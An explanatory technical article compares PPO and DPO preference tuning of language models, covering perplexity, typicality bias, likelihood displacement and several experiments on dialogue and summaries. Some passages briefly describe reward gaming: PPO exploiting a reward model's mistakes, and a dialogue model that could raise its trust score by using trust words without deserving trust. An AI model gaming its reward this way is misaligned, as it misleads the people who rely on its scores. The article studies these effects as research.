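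Perplexity also depends on whether the model sees the context and which tokens are counted. Yoshida and colleagues give the model the conversation but count only the reply's tokens. Leaving out the context distorts the result for short texts, because the opening words are hard to predict without information about the topic. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) first scored short stories without their prompts, and a one-word story, "Silence", had an average negative log-probability of 6.2, or a perplexity of about 490. They then rescored all the stories with the prompt in front.

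The way perplexity is averaged across replies also affects the score. If 99 replies have a perplexity of 20 and one broken reply of the same length has 10,000, the mean perplexity is 120. Averaging the log-probabilities and taking the exponential of the negative average gives 21.

Lower perplexity isn't always better, even when the conventions for measuring it are settled. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier findings that human writing isn't the text to which a model assigns the highest probability, and that generated text is worse when its likelihood is very high or very low.

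### Two measurements with one name

Own-reply perplexity, which Yoshida and colleagues report, uses replies that the tuned model writes, and the untuned model scores them.

Held-out perplexity is computed from the probabilities a tuned model assigns to test-set replies that people preferred. The replies are the same for every method. Ahmadian and colleagues report this measure. It does not evaluate the model's own replies, so a model can write fluently and still do badly on it because it would have answered differently.

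Papers usually call both "perplexity" and present both as measures of fluency, so figures from two papers may measure unrelated quantities.

### Own-reply perplexity is entropy plus drift

The KL penalty splits into the policy's entropy and the average log-probability of its replies under the reference model. Rearranging that split gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=H(\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

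The left side is the average negative log-probability of the policy's replies under the reference model, and its exponential is the own-reply perplexity (ignoring the division by length). Tuning usually lowers the entropy, because the policy concentrates on fewer replies, and raises the KL divergence, because the policy moves away from the reference model. Perplexity falls if the drop in entropy is larger than the rise in KL divergence, and rises if it is smaller.

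In the three-reply example, the reference model gives "Yes." a probability of 0.5, the warm reply 0.3 and the off-topic reply 0.2. The table shows the optimal policy with $\beta=1$ under different rewards, treating each reply as a single token:

| Rewards for "Yes.", warm, off-topic | Entropy | KL divergence | Own-reply perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 1.030 | 0 | 2.80 |
| 1, 2, 0 (warm reply scores highest) | 0.836 | 0.205 | 2.83 |
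| 2, 1, 0 ("Yes." scores highest) | 0.628 | 0.192 | 2.27 |
| 1, 0, 2 (off-topic reply scores highest) | 0.941 | 0.232 | 3.23 |

The policy drifts about equally far in all three cases, yet perplexity barely rises in one, falls sharply in another and rises in the third. The direction depends on how probable the favoured reply was to begin with. If the policy always gave one reply, its perplexity would be 2 for "Yes.", 3.33 for the warm reply and 5 for the off-topic one. A rise can therefore mean that the model's replies have become more thoughtful or that they have stopped making sense, and perplexity alone can't distinguish the two.

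DPO and PPO may affect own-reply perplexity differently in practice, although they have the same optimum and so in theory should move it by the same amount in the same direction. Yoshida and colleagues found that DPO mostly lowered it and PPO mostly raised it, even though only PPO's objective directly penalises new replies that are improbable under the reference model.

Length complicates this further, because the identity applies to whole replies while published perplexities are averages per token. The first token of a reply is typically the hardest to predict. In Ahmadian and colleagues' SFT version of Llama-7B, the single most probable token held about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 held more than 90%. Suppose the first token has a negative log-probability of 3 and every later token has 1. A 16-token reply then has a perplexity of 3.08 and a 104-token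 reply has 2.77, although neither is better written. A method that makes replies longer may lower own-reply perplexity for this reason alone.

### Do preference data favour typical text?

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people tend to choose the more predictable of two replies, which it calls typicality bias. If they do, any method that follows their choices should lower own-reply perplexity. The paper links the bias to findings in cognitive psychology that people like the familiar. It also argues that the bias causes much of the loss of variety in tuned models, which earlier work had attributed to the training algorithms.

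Their evidence includes HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated replies. According to a summary by the data-science site Analytics Vidhya, they analysed nearly 7,000 pairs and found that annotators preferred the more typical reply about 17–19% more often, even when both were equally correct. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

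$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

An exponent above 1 exaggerates existing differences in probability. If the three replies were equally good and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.1, the exponent would be 2. The probability of "Yes." would rise from 0.50 to 0.66, and perplexity would fall from 2.80 to 2.49. With $\beta$ at 1, perplexity would fall only to 2.76. A weak KL penalty therefore turns a slight preference for familiar replies into a strong one. This applies to both PPO and DPO because the formula describes the optimum of their shared objective.

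Collecting more preferences wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it, because the annotators really do have that preference. The preference may not be a mistake, though, because replies matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and tone, and the clearer reply may well also be the more probable one.

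The bias may also be weaker when language models do the labelling. Nik Khah and Bahreini had models from two open 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, pick the better of two stories, and measured how far the choice depended on predictability with length held fixed. The OLMo-2 models slightly favoured the more predictable story at every stage of training, while the Zephyr models slightly favoured the less predictable one. Only the OLMo-2 base model's preference was clearly different from zero. The test used ten prompts, so it could have missed an effect of a few percentage points. The results also conflict with an earlier study the paper cites, in which model judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did.

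### How much of the change comes from DPO?

The same experiment also measured the two families as writers, which helps to separate the effect of DPO from that of SFT. Each training stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of the ten prompts, and the other family's base model scored them. Converted to perplexity, the results were:

| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
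| Base model | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| After SFT | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| After DPO | 5.9 | 5.0 |

SFT accounts for the entire drop in perplexity. DPO then raises it slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. A study that compared the final model with the base model would conclude that SFT and DPO together made the writing much more predictable, while one that started from the SFT model, as most DPO–PPO comparisons do, would find almost no change.

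Perplexity also depends on which model does the scoring. Nik Khah and Bahreini compared the score each story got from its own family's final model with the score from that family's base model. In the OLMo-2 family, the final model's negative log-probability per token was lower than the base model's by 0.12 for the SFT stories and by 0.57 for the DPO stories. Neither model had written the stories. So DPO moved the writing towards a style that the family's final model predicts more easily, without making it more predictable to an outside model. Neither kind of score is quite own-reply perplexity, which would require the SFT model to do the scoring.

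DPO can make a model more repetitive without changing its perplexity much, because diversity corresponds to the entropy term alone. If DPO lowers entropy and raises the KL divergence by a similar amount, perplexity stays about the same while the replies grow more alike, as in the row of the three-reply table where the warm reply scores highest. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In that work, between 40% and 79% of the questions in a factual benchmark drew answers with only one meaning after tuning.

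Studies still disagree about how SFT affects diversity. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite other work that found SFT to be a major source of lost diversity, while *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that SFT can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO often worsens held-out perplexity, even though it trains on replies that people preferred. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log-probability of the chosen replies falls during training, but the DPO loss still goes down because the log-probability of the rejected replies falls further.

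The shape of the loss permits this. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the chosen reply starts at a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1. With $\beta=0.1$, raising the chosen reply's probability to 0.9 and leaving the rejected one's unchanged reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.65. Halving the chosen reply's probability to 0.2 while cutting the rejected one's to 0.001 reduces the loss to 0.52. A probability can't rise above 1 but can shrink by any factor, so most of the possible reduction in loss comes from making the rejected reply less likely.

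That doesn't yet explain why the chosen reply should fall, because each DPO step explicitly pushes it up. Razin and colleagues trace the fall to similarity between the two replies, using the simplest case they could build. Models had to say whether they agreed with a statement, in a single token. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, each model received DPO training on one prompt. The chosen token lost probability in every run:

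| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability, before and at its lowest | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, Yes |

Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign when the probability shifts to something equally good, such as another spelling of the same word, and catastrophic when it shifts to something much worse, such as the opposite answer.

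A toy example shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can lead it to answer "Yes". A model represents each token as a vector, and tokens with related meanings often have related vectors. In this example, each vector is a single number: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". A DPO step shifts the model's internal state by the chosen token's number minus the rejected token's, which is −1 − (−2) = +1. Each token's score then changes by its own number times that shift, so "Yes" gains 1, "No" loses 1 and "Never" loses 2. The subtraction cancels what the two replies have in common, and the remaining difference happens to point towards agreement.

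For longer replies, Razin and colleagues measure similarity by adding up the model's internal vectors over each reply and comparing the totals. In their most worrying case, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs from the data prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

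Such pairs are common in ordinary datasets. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from UltraFeedback, a widely used set of model-written replies ranked by GPT-4. In one pair, both the chosen and the rejected reply are "Female." In another, both say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one adds that he is the protagonist. For an SFT version of Llama 3-8B, the researchers found that the gradients of the two replies pointed in broadly the same direction in 71.4% of test pairs, so lowering the probability of the rejected reply also lowered that of the chosen one. They also found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of chosen replies on test data as well as on the training pairs, which, apart from the division by length, is a rise in held-out perplexity.

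Interference between different pairs may also make chosen replies less probable. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one gradient step on a single pair made the chosen reply more probable, but one step on a whole dataset made many chosen replies less probable. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between replies, which cause an update for one reply to change the probability of others. Razin and colleagues' runs show that training on one pair can be enough to make the chosen reply less probable, but those were full training runs in which each reply was a single token.

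Displacement can persist once it starts, though how often it does depends heavily on the setting. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs (passes through the data). Of the chosen summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. With the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the figure was 35.57%.

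Pipano and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. They prove that the DPO loss is the same whether the KL penalty covers all possible replies or only those in the dataset. The optimal policy under the narrower penalty gives every reply in the dataset, including the chosen ones, at most 37% of its original probability, provided some reply outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Because both objectives have the same loss, DPO training can drift towards the unwanted objective, the one with the narrower penalty.

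Mild displacement did no visible damage to the summaries, but prolonged training produced both severe displacement and worse summaries. After one epoch, when many chosen summaries had already lost probability, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time. The win rate fell to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four. With a modified loss that strengthens the penalty on a reply as its probability drops, the win rate stayed at about 51% throughout. These results fit the idea that severe displacement makes summaries worse, but they don't prove it, because the modified loss changes more than displacement.

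PPO lacks this mechanism because its loss doesn't include the dataset's replies. Its held-out perplexity can still get worse indirectly, because a PPO model that converges on one way of answering will give low probability to other good answers, including those in the test set.

### PPO and DPO on Anthropic's dialogues

Ahmadian and colleagues directly compare the two methods on held-out perplexity. They started from Llama-7B and used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, which contain about 112,000 training pairs. The dataset has no separate examples for SFT, so they ran SFT on the preferred replies. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and set $\beta$ to 0.1 for the preference tuning. For the win rates, GPT-4 judged whether the model's reply was more helpful than the one people had preferred in the dataset. It could also answer "Neither", and the paper doesn't say how those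 cases count.

Besides PPO and DPO, the comparison also included simpler reinforcement-learning methods. Vanilla policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda=1$ and without clipping. REINFORCE treats the whole reply as one action. RLOO extends REINFORCE by sampling several replies to each prompt and using the average reward of the other replies as each reply's baseline.

| Method | Held-out perplexity | Mean length in tokens | Diversity of single tokens | Diversity of token pairs | Win rate against preferred replies |
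|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40.4 | 16.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 32.0% |
| DPO | 33.8 | 104.4 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 61.9% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 39.0 | 39.1 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 27.2 | 47.2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four samples | 27.6 | 60.6 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 64.1% |

A perplexity of 40.4 means that the PPO model gave the tokens of the preferred replies a typical probability of 2.5%, against 3.0% for the DPO model. The table has no row for the SFT model, so it doesn't show whether either method raised or lowered perplexity. Since SFT had trained directly on preferred replies from this dataset, both methods probably raised it.

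PPO's high perplexity may have more to do with stopping early than with fluency. Perplexity is measured on the same preferred replies for every method, so the length of a model's own replies doesn't affect it directly. But a model that usually stops after one sentence assigns a high probability to ending there, which leaves little for the next word when a preferred reply continues. Suppose the PPO model assigns a 90% probability to stopping at the end of each sentence. This raises the next word's negative log-probability by 2.3. If this happened once every 15 tokens, it would raise a perplexity of 33.8 to about 39, most of the gap between DPO and PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

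The models' sample replies to "Why does it hurt when I stretch too hard?" support the idea that the PPO model was terse rather than incoherent. Its whole answer, "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury," is fluent English. The DPO model wrote 93 words, used "minor" six times and gave nearly the same clause about soreness and injury twice. The diversity scores measure such repetition as the share of tokens or token pairs that are distinct. They favour short text almost automatically. All nine words of PPO's answer are different, compared with only 42 of DPO's 93. PPO's lead in diversity is therefore weak evidence of how varied its ideas were.

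Perplexity is also a poor guide to what the judge preferred. Going from PPO to vanilla policy gradient lowers it by only 1.4 but adds 20 points to the win rate. REINFORCE has a much lower perplexity than DPO but also a lower win rate. Training on fresh replies doesn't generally lead to figures as poor as PPO's, because RLOO also trains on them and has a lower perplexity and a slightly higher win rate than DPO.

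The win rates partly follow response length, and a judge asked about helpfulness may well reward longer responses. DPO again beat PPO on the same dialogues with another starting model, Pythia-6.9B, by 39.0% to 29.2%. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the task calls for brevity, PPO's win rate was 67.6% and DPO's was 66.6%.

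## What happened when both methods were trained on the same learned reward?

In Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison, PPO learned from a reward model, while DPO learned directly from people's choices. Yoshida and colleagues (January 2025) used one reward model for both methods. It scored PPO's replies and picked the chosen reply in each of DPO's pairs. DPO raised the learned reward in every run, while PPO hardly changed it. A human rater also put DPO first on average, though not for every impression. However, because of some details of the training, these PPO runs may not fairly represent what PPO can do.

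### A reward model for whole conversations

Yoshida and colleagues wanted to improve the impression a whole conversation leaves, so they needed ratings of whole conversations. These came from a chatbot project by Sugiyama, Mizukami and colleagues (2021), *Empirical Analysis of Training Strategies of Transformer-based Japanese Chit-chat Systems*, in which 32 crowdworkers chatted with different versions of a Japanese chatbot. Each conversation had 15 turns on each side, and the crowdworkers then rated their own conversations from 0 to 10 on statements such as "I felt that the system had feelings." Yoshida and colleagues used twelve of these statements as rewards: agency, attentiveness, consistency, ease, empathy, emotion, enjoyability, humanness, personality, topic, trust and "respeak", the wish to talk to the system again.

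Yoshida and colleagues set aside a tenth of the 1,600 rated conversations for validation and another tenth for testing, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Japanese model to predict all twelve scores. On the test conversations, its predictions had rank correlations with the human scores ranging from 0.76 for personality to 0.89 for trust. The correlations were only 0.32 to 0.55 for a 1.8-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training, and 0.18 to 0.41 for GPT-3.5 with a prompt.

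These correlations are high, but they measure how well the model ranks different conversations. PPO and DPO need it to rank different replies to the same conversation, which is harder. A reward model could do well on the first task by separating a conversation that is friendly throughout from one full of contradictions, and still be poor at ranking two possible next replies by friendliness. Yoshida and colleagues didn't measure how well their model ranks replies to the same conversation.

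In a Japanese-language paper on the experiment, *LLMを用いた対話印象評価による対話システム学習とその分析*, by 吉田 (Yoshida), 水上 (Mizukami) and colleagues (2025), the same team reports that five of the impressions (ease, enjoyability, empathy, humanness and respeak) correlate with one another at about 0.8 or more in the human ratings. Twelve similar results are therefore weaker evidence than twelve independent tests would be.

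The Japanese account also examines which words raise the trust score. It uses three standard methods of attributing a model's output to its input to compare words that an emotion dictionary lists as conveying trust with all the words in the input. On average, trust words contributed more under integrated gradients (1.46 against 0.50 for all words) and SHAP (0.002 against 0.001), but less under plain gradients (−0.05 against 0.03). So the reward model probably learned to give higher scores for words that convey trust. That is sensible, but a dialogue model might raise its score by using such words more often, whether or not its replies deserve more trust.

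### The 48 training runs

The two chat models, calm2-7b-chat and youri-7b-chat ("calm" and "youri" below), each have 7 billion parameters. Each combination of model, method and impression had its own run, for a total of 48.

The contexts came from 20,000 short dialogues, also collected in Sugiyama and colleagues' project. Each has four utterances and starts from a situation that illustrates one of 32 emotion words. To keep costs down, a single crowdworker wrote both sides of each dialogue. The reward model was trained on real chats of about 30 turns, rated by a participant, but was used here to score replies in invented exchanges of at most four. Yoshida and colleagues do not report checking how well its scores match people's ratings on these shorter dialogues.

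DPO used pairs of replies that the model had generated before training. These pairs were closer to PPO's data than a public dataset would have been, but they stayed fixed while PPO kept sampling and scoring new replies.

PPO made 2 passes through the training data, following the InstructGPT recipe, while DPO made 120. If each of the 16,000 training dialogues supplied one context, then with batches of 256, PPO would have seen about 125 batches and DPO 7,500. An equal number of passes wouldn't necessarily be fairer, because PPO has to generate and score replies during training, which takes more computation per pass. Still, PPO's training looks short. The main run in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a study of how to keep PPO stable, lasted 10,000 training steps.

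DPO's 120 passes are unusual too. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes DPO runs of up to three passes on another preference dataset, in which the loss on held-out pairs was lowest after the first pass. Yoshida and colleagues instead kept the DPO model with the lowest loss on the training pairs, a criterion that can't detect overfitting. Even if DPO did overfit, it still outperformed PPO.

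### What happened to the reward and perplexity

The table averages the twelve runs for each model and method. For perplexity it gives the median, because one PPO run had an extreme value.

| Measurement | calm: untuned | calm: PPO | calm: DPO | youri: untuned | youri: PPO | youri: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, 0–10 | 5.24 | 5.25 | 5.82 | 5.07 | 5.04 | 5.49 |
| Own-reply perplexity (median) | 38.6 | 41.5 | 32.2 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 21.6 |
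| Human rank, 1–3 (1 is best) | 2.03 | 1.80 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| Ranked level with or above untuned | – | 65% | 69% | – | 61% | 69% |
| Human naturalness, 1–5 | 2.47 | 2.58 | 2.74 | 2.08 | 1.80 | 2.04 |

DPO raised the reward in all 24 of its runs, by 0.40 to 0.76 points on calm and 0.30 to 0.58 on youri, on a ten-point scale. The reward model scores the context and the reply together, but training can change only the reply, which limits how much the score can rise.

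PPO changed the reward by between −0.01 and +0.04 on calm. On youri, the changes ranged from −0.38 to +0.18, and the reward fell for seven of the twelve impressions. Such drops aren't normal for PPO. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), for example, reports that the average reward grew steadily when PPO trained a 7-billion-parameter model.

DPO lowered perplexity in all 12 calm runs and 9 of the 12 youri runs, while PPO raised it in all 12 calm runs and 11 of the 12 youri runs. The largest increase was in the PPO youri run for ease, where perplexity reached 913.5.

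That figure may come from a minority of broken replies. If Yoshida and colleagues took a plain mean over replies, it could result from one reply in ten having a perplexity of 8,800 and the rest being near 38. The naturalness ratings are consistent with this, since they fell only from 1.97 to 1.77 in the ease run, the smallest drop among the ten youri runs in which PPO made replies less natural. If most of the replies had turned to gibberish, the drop should have been larger.

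PPO's rise in perplexity on calm is less secure than a count of 12 out of 12 suggests. The same untuned model appears in every row of the paper's results, so its perplexity shouldn't depend on which impression a run targets. Yet it starts at 42.12 for agency, falls row by row to 38.55 and stays there for the last six impressions. Random variation would scatter the values rather than lower them steadily, and the paper doesn't explain the decline. At 3.6 points, the decline is larger than PPO's average rise of 2.6. If every PPO run on calm were compared with 42.12, nine of the twelve would show a fall. DPO's drop on calm and PPO's rise on youri are large enough to hold with either baseline.

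### What the rater preferred

For each impression, one rater ranked the replies of the untuned, PPO and DPO models to 100 contexts. DPO had a better average rank than PPO in 17 of the 24 comparisons and a worse one in 6, and they tied in 1.

Most of the individual gaps are small compared with chance variation. For a share near 0.6 with 100 items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100}}\approx0.05$$

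so a reported 60% is compatible with anything from about 50% to 70%. For the difference between two such shares, the margin is about 14 points if they are independent. Only 4 of the 24 gaps between DPO's and PPO's shares are that large, and all four favour DPO. The margin is probably too wide, because the rater compared both methods with the same untuned replies. But it also leaves something out. It covers the choice of contexts, not the choice of rater, and a second rater might have had different tastes.

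These shares count ties as wins, so a model can score above 50% without improving. On youri, PPO's share is 61% even though its average rank is the same as the untuned model's, 1.82. A share near 61% therefore corresponds to no improvement on that model, and DPO's 69% is a moderate gain. For consistency on youri, PPO's share is 65% even though its average rank is worse than the untuned model's, 1.66 against 1.48.

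The reward didn't predict which impressions the rater would find improved. These are five of the twelve calm runs, ordered by how much DPO raised the reward:

| Impression | DPO's reward gain | Rank: untuned | Rank: PPO | Rank: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | +0.76 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 1.84 |
| Emotion | +0.70 | 2.07 | 1.82 | 1.47 |
| Ease | +0.53 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 2.01 |
| Trust | +0.47 | 2.10 | 1.87 | 1.56 |
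| Empathy | +0.40 | 2.19 | 1.84 | 1.44 |

DPO ranked last on the impression where its reward rose most, and had one of its clearest wins where its reward rose least. Across all twelve impressions, the correlation between DPO's reward gain and its improvement in rank over the untuned model is −0.18 on calm and −0.09 on youri, which is no visible relation given so few points and such noisy ranks. The reward may still have been useful, since the rater usually preferred DPO's replies to the untuned model's.

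The last place for agency could be due to chance, as the three ranks are within 0.1 of each other. Chance is a less likely explanation for ease, where DPO raised the reward from 6.71 to 7.24 but the rater preferred the untuned reply in 53 of 100 cases. One possible reason is that Yoshida and colleagues' rater had to judge ease from a single reply in somebody else's conversation, whereas Sugiyama and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed or disagreed that continuing the dialogue was easy after 15 turns of doing so themselves.

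PPO showed the reverse pattern on calm. Its average reward rose by 0.01, but the rater ranked it above the untuned model for all twelve impressions. Either PPO improved something the reward model didn't measure, or the rater responded to some feature unrelated to the impressions, such as length.

Both methods improved naturalness on calm, DPO more than PPO. On youri, naturalness fell from 2.08 to 1.80 with PPO and to 2.04 with DPO. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that both methods make replies more natural, but only the calm results support this. Yoshida, Mizukami and Kawano repeat the claim that tuning enhances naturalness in the abstract of a later journal article.

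The untuned scores also give a rough idea of the noise here. On youri, the rater's average for the untuned model ranged from 1.91 to 2.33 across the twelve impressions, although the model never changed, so a single gap of 0.2 is hard to interpret. PPO's loss of naturalness is more convincing because it appeared in ten of the twelve runs.

The Japanese instructions describe the naturalness scale more mildly than the English paper does, with 3 as "can't say either way" and 2 as "somewhat unnatural". With either method, calm's replies average between these two ratings, while PPO's average on youri is slightly worse than "somewhat unnatural".

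The rater may also have applied the criteria inconsistently. The humanness statement was that the system's utterances were "humanlike and natural", but the rater was told to ignore naturalness when ranking. In the calm runs for humanness, the rater ranked PPO's replies first on that statement but gave them the lowest naturalness score of the three.

### Is higher perplexity the price of following the reward?

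Yoshida and colleagues attribute the perplexity results to what each method adapts to. DPO trains on text that the untuned model generated, so its replies become more predictable to that model. PPO adapts to the reward model instead, and its replies become less like what the untuned model would generate.

A model that simply imitated a large sample of its own replies would keep roughly the same perplexity. Own-reply perplexity reflects entropy plus drift, so it falls only if training concentrates the model on fewer replies by enough to outweigh the drift. DPO could do this in two ways. The reward model may favour replies that were already probable, or the loss may keep widening the gap between chosen and rejected replies until little variety is left, which could plausibly happen over 120 passes. Comparing the untuned model's perplexity on the chosen and rejected replies would help to separate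 these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

The youri results also show that perplexity can fall sharply with almost no gain in naturalness. In the personality run, DPO cut perplexity from 21.95 to 12.53, by far the largest drop, while naturalness went from 2.08 to 2.09. The three DPO runs in which perplexity rose (ease, enjoyability and topic) all lost some naturalness, so a rise in perplexity may have been a more reliable sign of worse naturalness than a fall was of better naturalness.

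A more basic problem with the explanation for PPO is that PPO gained almost no reward, though it should have gained some if adapting to the reward model had raised its perplexity. The run with the worst perplexity, ease on youri, also had the biggest loss of reward. So PPO moved away from the untuned model without getting closer to responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO adapted to the same reward model far more successfully and mostly lowered perplexity.

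A model can drift like this without learning anything useful. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarking generated text, describes a method that pushes a language model away from its most probable tokens to hide a message rather than to improve the text. This raised median perplexity from 4.22 to 9.58. PPO's rise on youri, from 22 to 39, is a little smaller in proportion.

Noise in the training signal could have had a similar effect. Suppose two replies to a cheerful context score 6.5 and 6.1, and two replies to a gloomy one score 4.2 and 3.8. DPO compares replies only within a context, so it learns to prefer the 6.5 to the 6.1 and the 4.2 to the 3.8, and the difference between contexts has no effect. PPO relies on its critic to remove that difference. A good critic would predict about 6.3 for the first context and 4.0 for the second. A critic that had learned only the overall average,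 5.15, would lead PPO to reinforce both replies to the cheerful context, including the worse one, and to discourage both replies to the gloomy one. These errors cancel out over many batches, but PPO may have had only about 125. The problem would be worse with a reward model that scores the whole conversation, because much of each score then depends on text the policy didn't write. This would account for both the flat reward and the drift, but it remains a guess because Yoshida and colleagues don't report how accurate the critic was.

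Ordinary instability may also explain PPO's poor results, at least on youri. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* lists the signs of a failing PPO run as shorter replies, incomplete sentences and a sudden drop in reward. Youri's lower rewards, higher perplexity and less natural replies would fit that description. They don't fit the collapse in *Secrets of RLHF*, where PPO over-optimised the reward, which kept rising while replies grew longer and perplexity fell. PPO is sensitive to its settings, and Yoshida and colleagues report neither its learning rate nor its KL coefficient, so readers can't tell whether different settings would have fixed the problem.

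### Dull replies

According to 吉田 and colleagues, PPO's output shifted as training went on towards dull replies that scored well with the reward model, such as "Yes" or "I think it's good". These replies suited the conversation but expressed little of the emotion or personality that the run was meant to encourage.

They trace this to the original ratings. People who found a conversation natural probably rated it higher on everything else too, so a reward model trained on those ratings scores natural conversations higher on every impression. The strong correlations between impressions support this, particularly since humanness, the one explicitly about naturalness, is among the five most closely related.

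This can explain why the reward model didn't prevent the drift towards dull replies, but not what caused it. If dull replies had scored higher than the ones they replaced, PPO's average reward would have risen as they became more common, but on calm it rose by only 0.01. The dull replies must therefore have scored about as well as the model's usual ones, so the reward didn't push PPO towards them. They also weren't the highest-scoring replies possible, as DPO found replies that scored over half a point higher.

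On calm, the human rater ranked PPO's replies above the untuned model's for emotion (1.82 against 2.07, where lower is better). That would be strange if most of PPO's replies had shrunk to "Yes". Perhaps only some had, or the untuned model's replies were even flatter.

Dull replies and higher perplexity are also an odd combination, because a stock phrase should be easy to predict. Length might explain it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used the language model GPT-2 to score well-written Wikipedia text. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the values became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. Removing the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280. But GPT-2 was given no preceding context, whereas the model in Yoshida and colleagues' measurement is given the conversation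 first, so length should have a weaker effect there.

Where a reply ends may matter more. Chat models often write several sentences, so the untuned model may assign a low probability to a reply ending after "Yes.", even if that is a likely opening. In the earlier example, "Yes." had a perplexity of 1.7. If the calculation also includes an end-of-text token with a probability of 0.02, the perplexity rises to 5.2. A drift towards abrupt answers could therefore raise perplexity even though every word in them is predictable. This can't be tested from the paper, which reports neither the lengths of the replies nor whether the end token counts.

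## Where does PPO reach a higher reward than DPO, and where does it not?

PPO usually raises the reward more than it did in Yoshida and colleagues' experiment, where the reward hardly rose. PPO outperformed DPO in two larger studies from 2024. Xu and colleagues found that PPO reached a clearly higher learned reward on English dialogue. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found that PPO led by less than a point on average across a broad set of benchmarks. Later results are mixed, and even in Xu and colleagues' data, DPO scores higher in one setting.

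### A reward model kept out of training

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They ran DPO on the dataset's preference pairs and PPO with a reward model fitted to such pairs. They also ran iterative DPO, in which a reward model labelled newly generated replies.

The researchers scored the results with a separate reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, that was not used in training. PPO tends to exploit the mistakes of the reward model it is trained on, so that model's scores would overstate PPO's performance. The OpenAssistant model also makes mistakes, but PPO could not learn to exploit them during training. However, the researchers kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest validation reward, and they don't say which reward model they used to measure it. If it was the OpenAssistant model, choosing the checkpoint this way could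 have inflated PPO's final scores.

GPT-4 also judged replies to 100 test queries. The researchers showed it each pair of replies in both orders and recorded a tie if its two verdicts conflicted.

| Model | OpenAssistant reward | Against the SFT model: win / tie / loss | Against the dataset's preferred reply: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 / 31 / 16 | 55 / 21 / 24 |
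| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54 / 33 / 13 | 55 / 18 / 27 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 / 29 / 13 | 57 / 21 / 22 |

PPO raised reward over the SFT model by more than twice as much as DPO did. Iterative DPO closed almost two-thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO, which suggests that much of PPO's advantage came from training on fresh replies scored by a reward model.

PPO also kept its lead when the researchers varied $\beta$, with its worst result above DPO's best. PPO scored between 0.629 and 0.720 at four values from 0 to 0.2, and DPO scored between 0.597 and 0.611 at the three values they tried. But the choice of data mattered about as much as the choice of method. When they trained on only one subset of the dataset, helpful-base, PPO fell to 0.602 and DPO to 0.544, barely above the SFT model.

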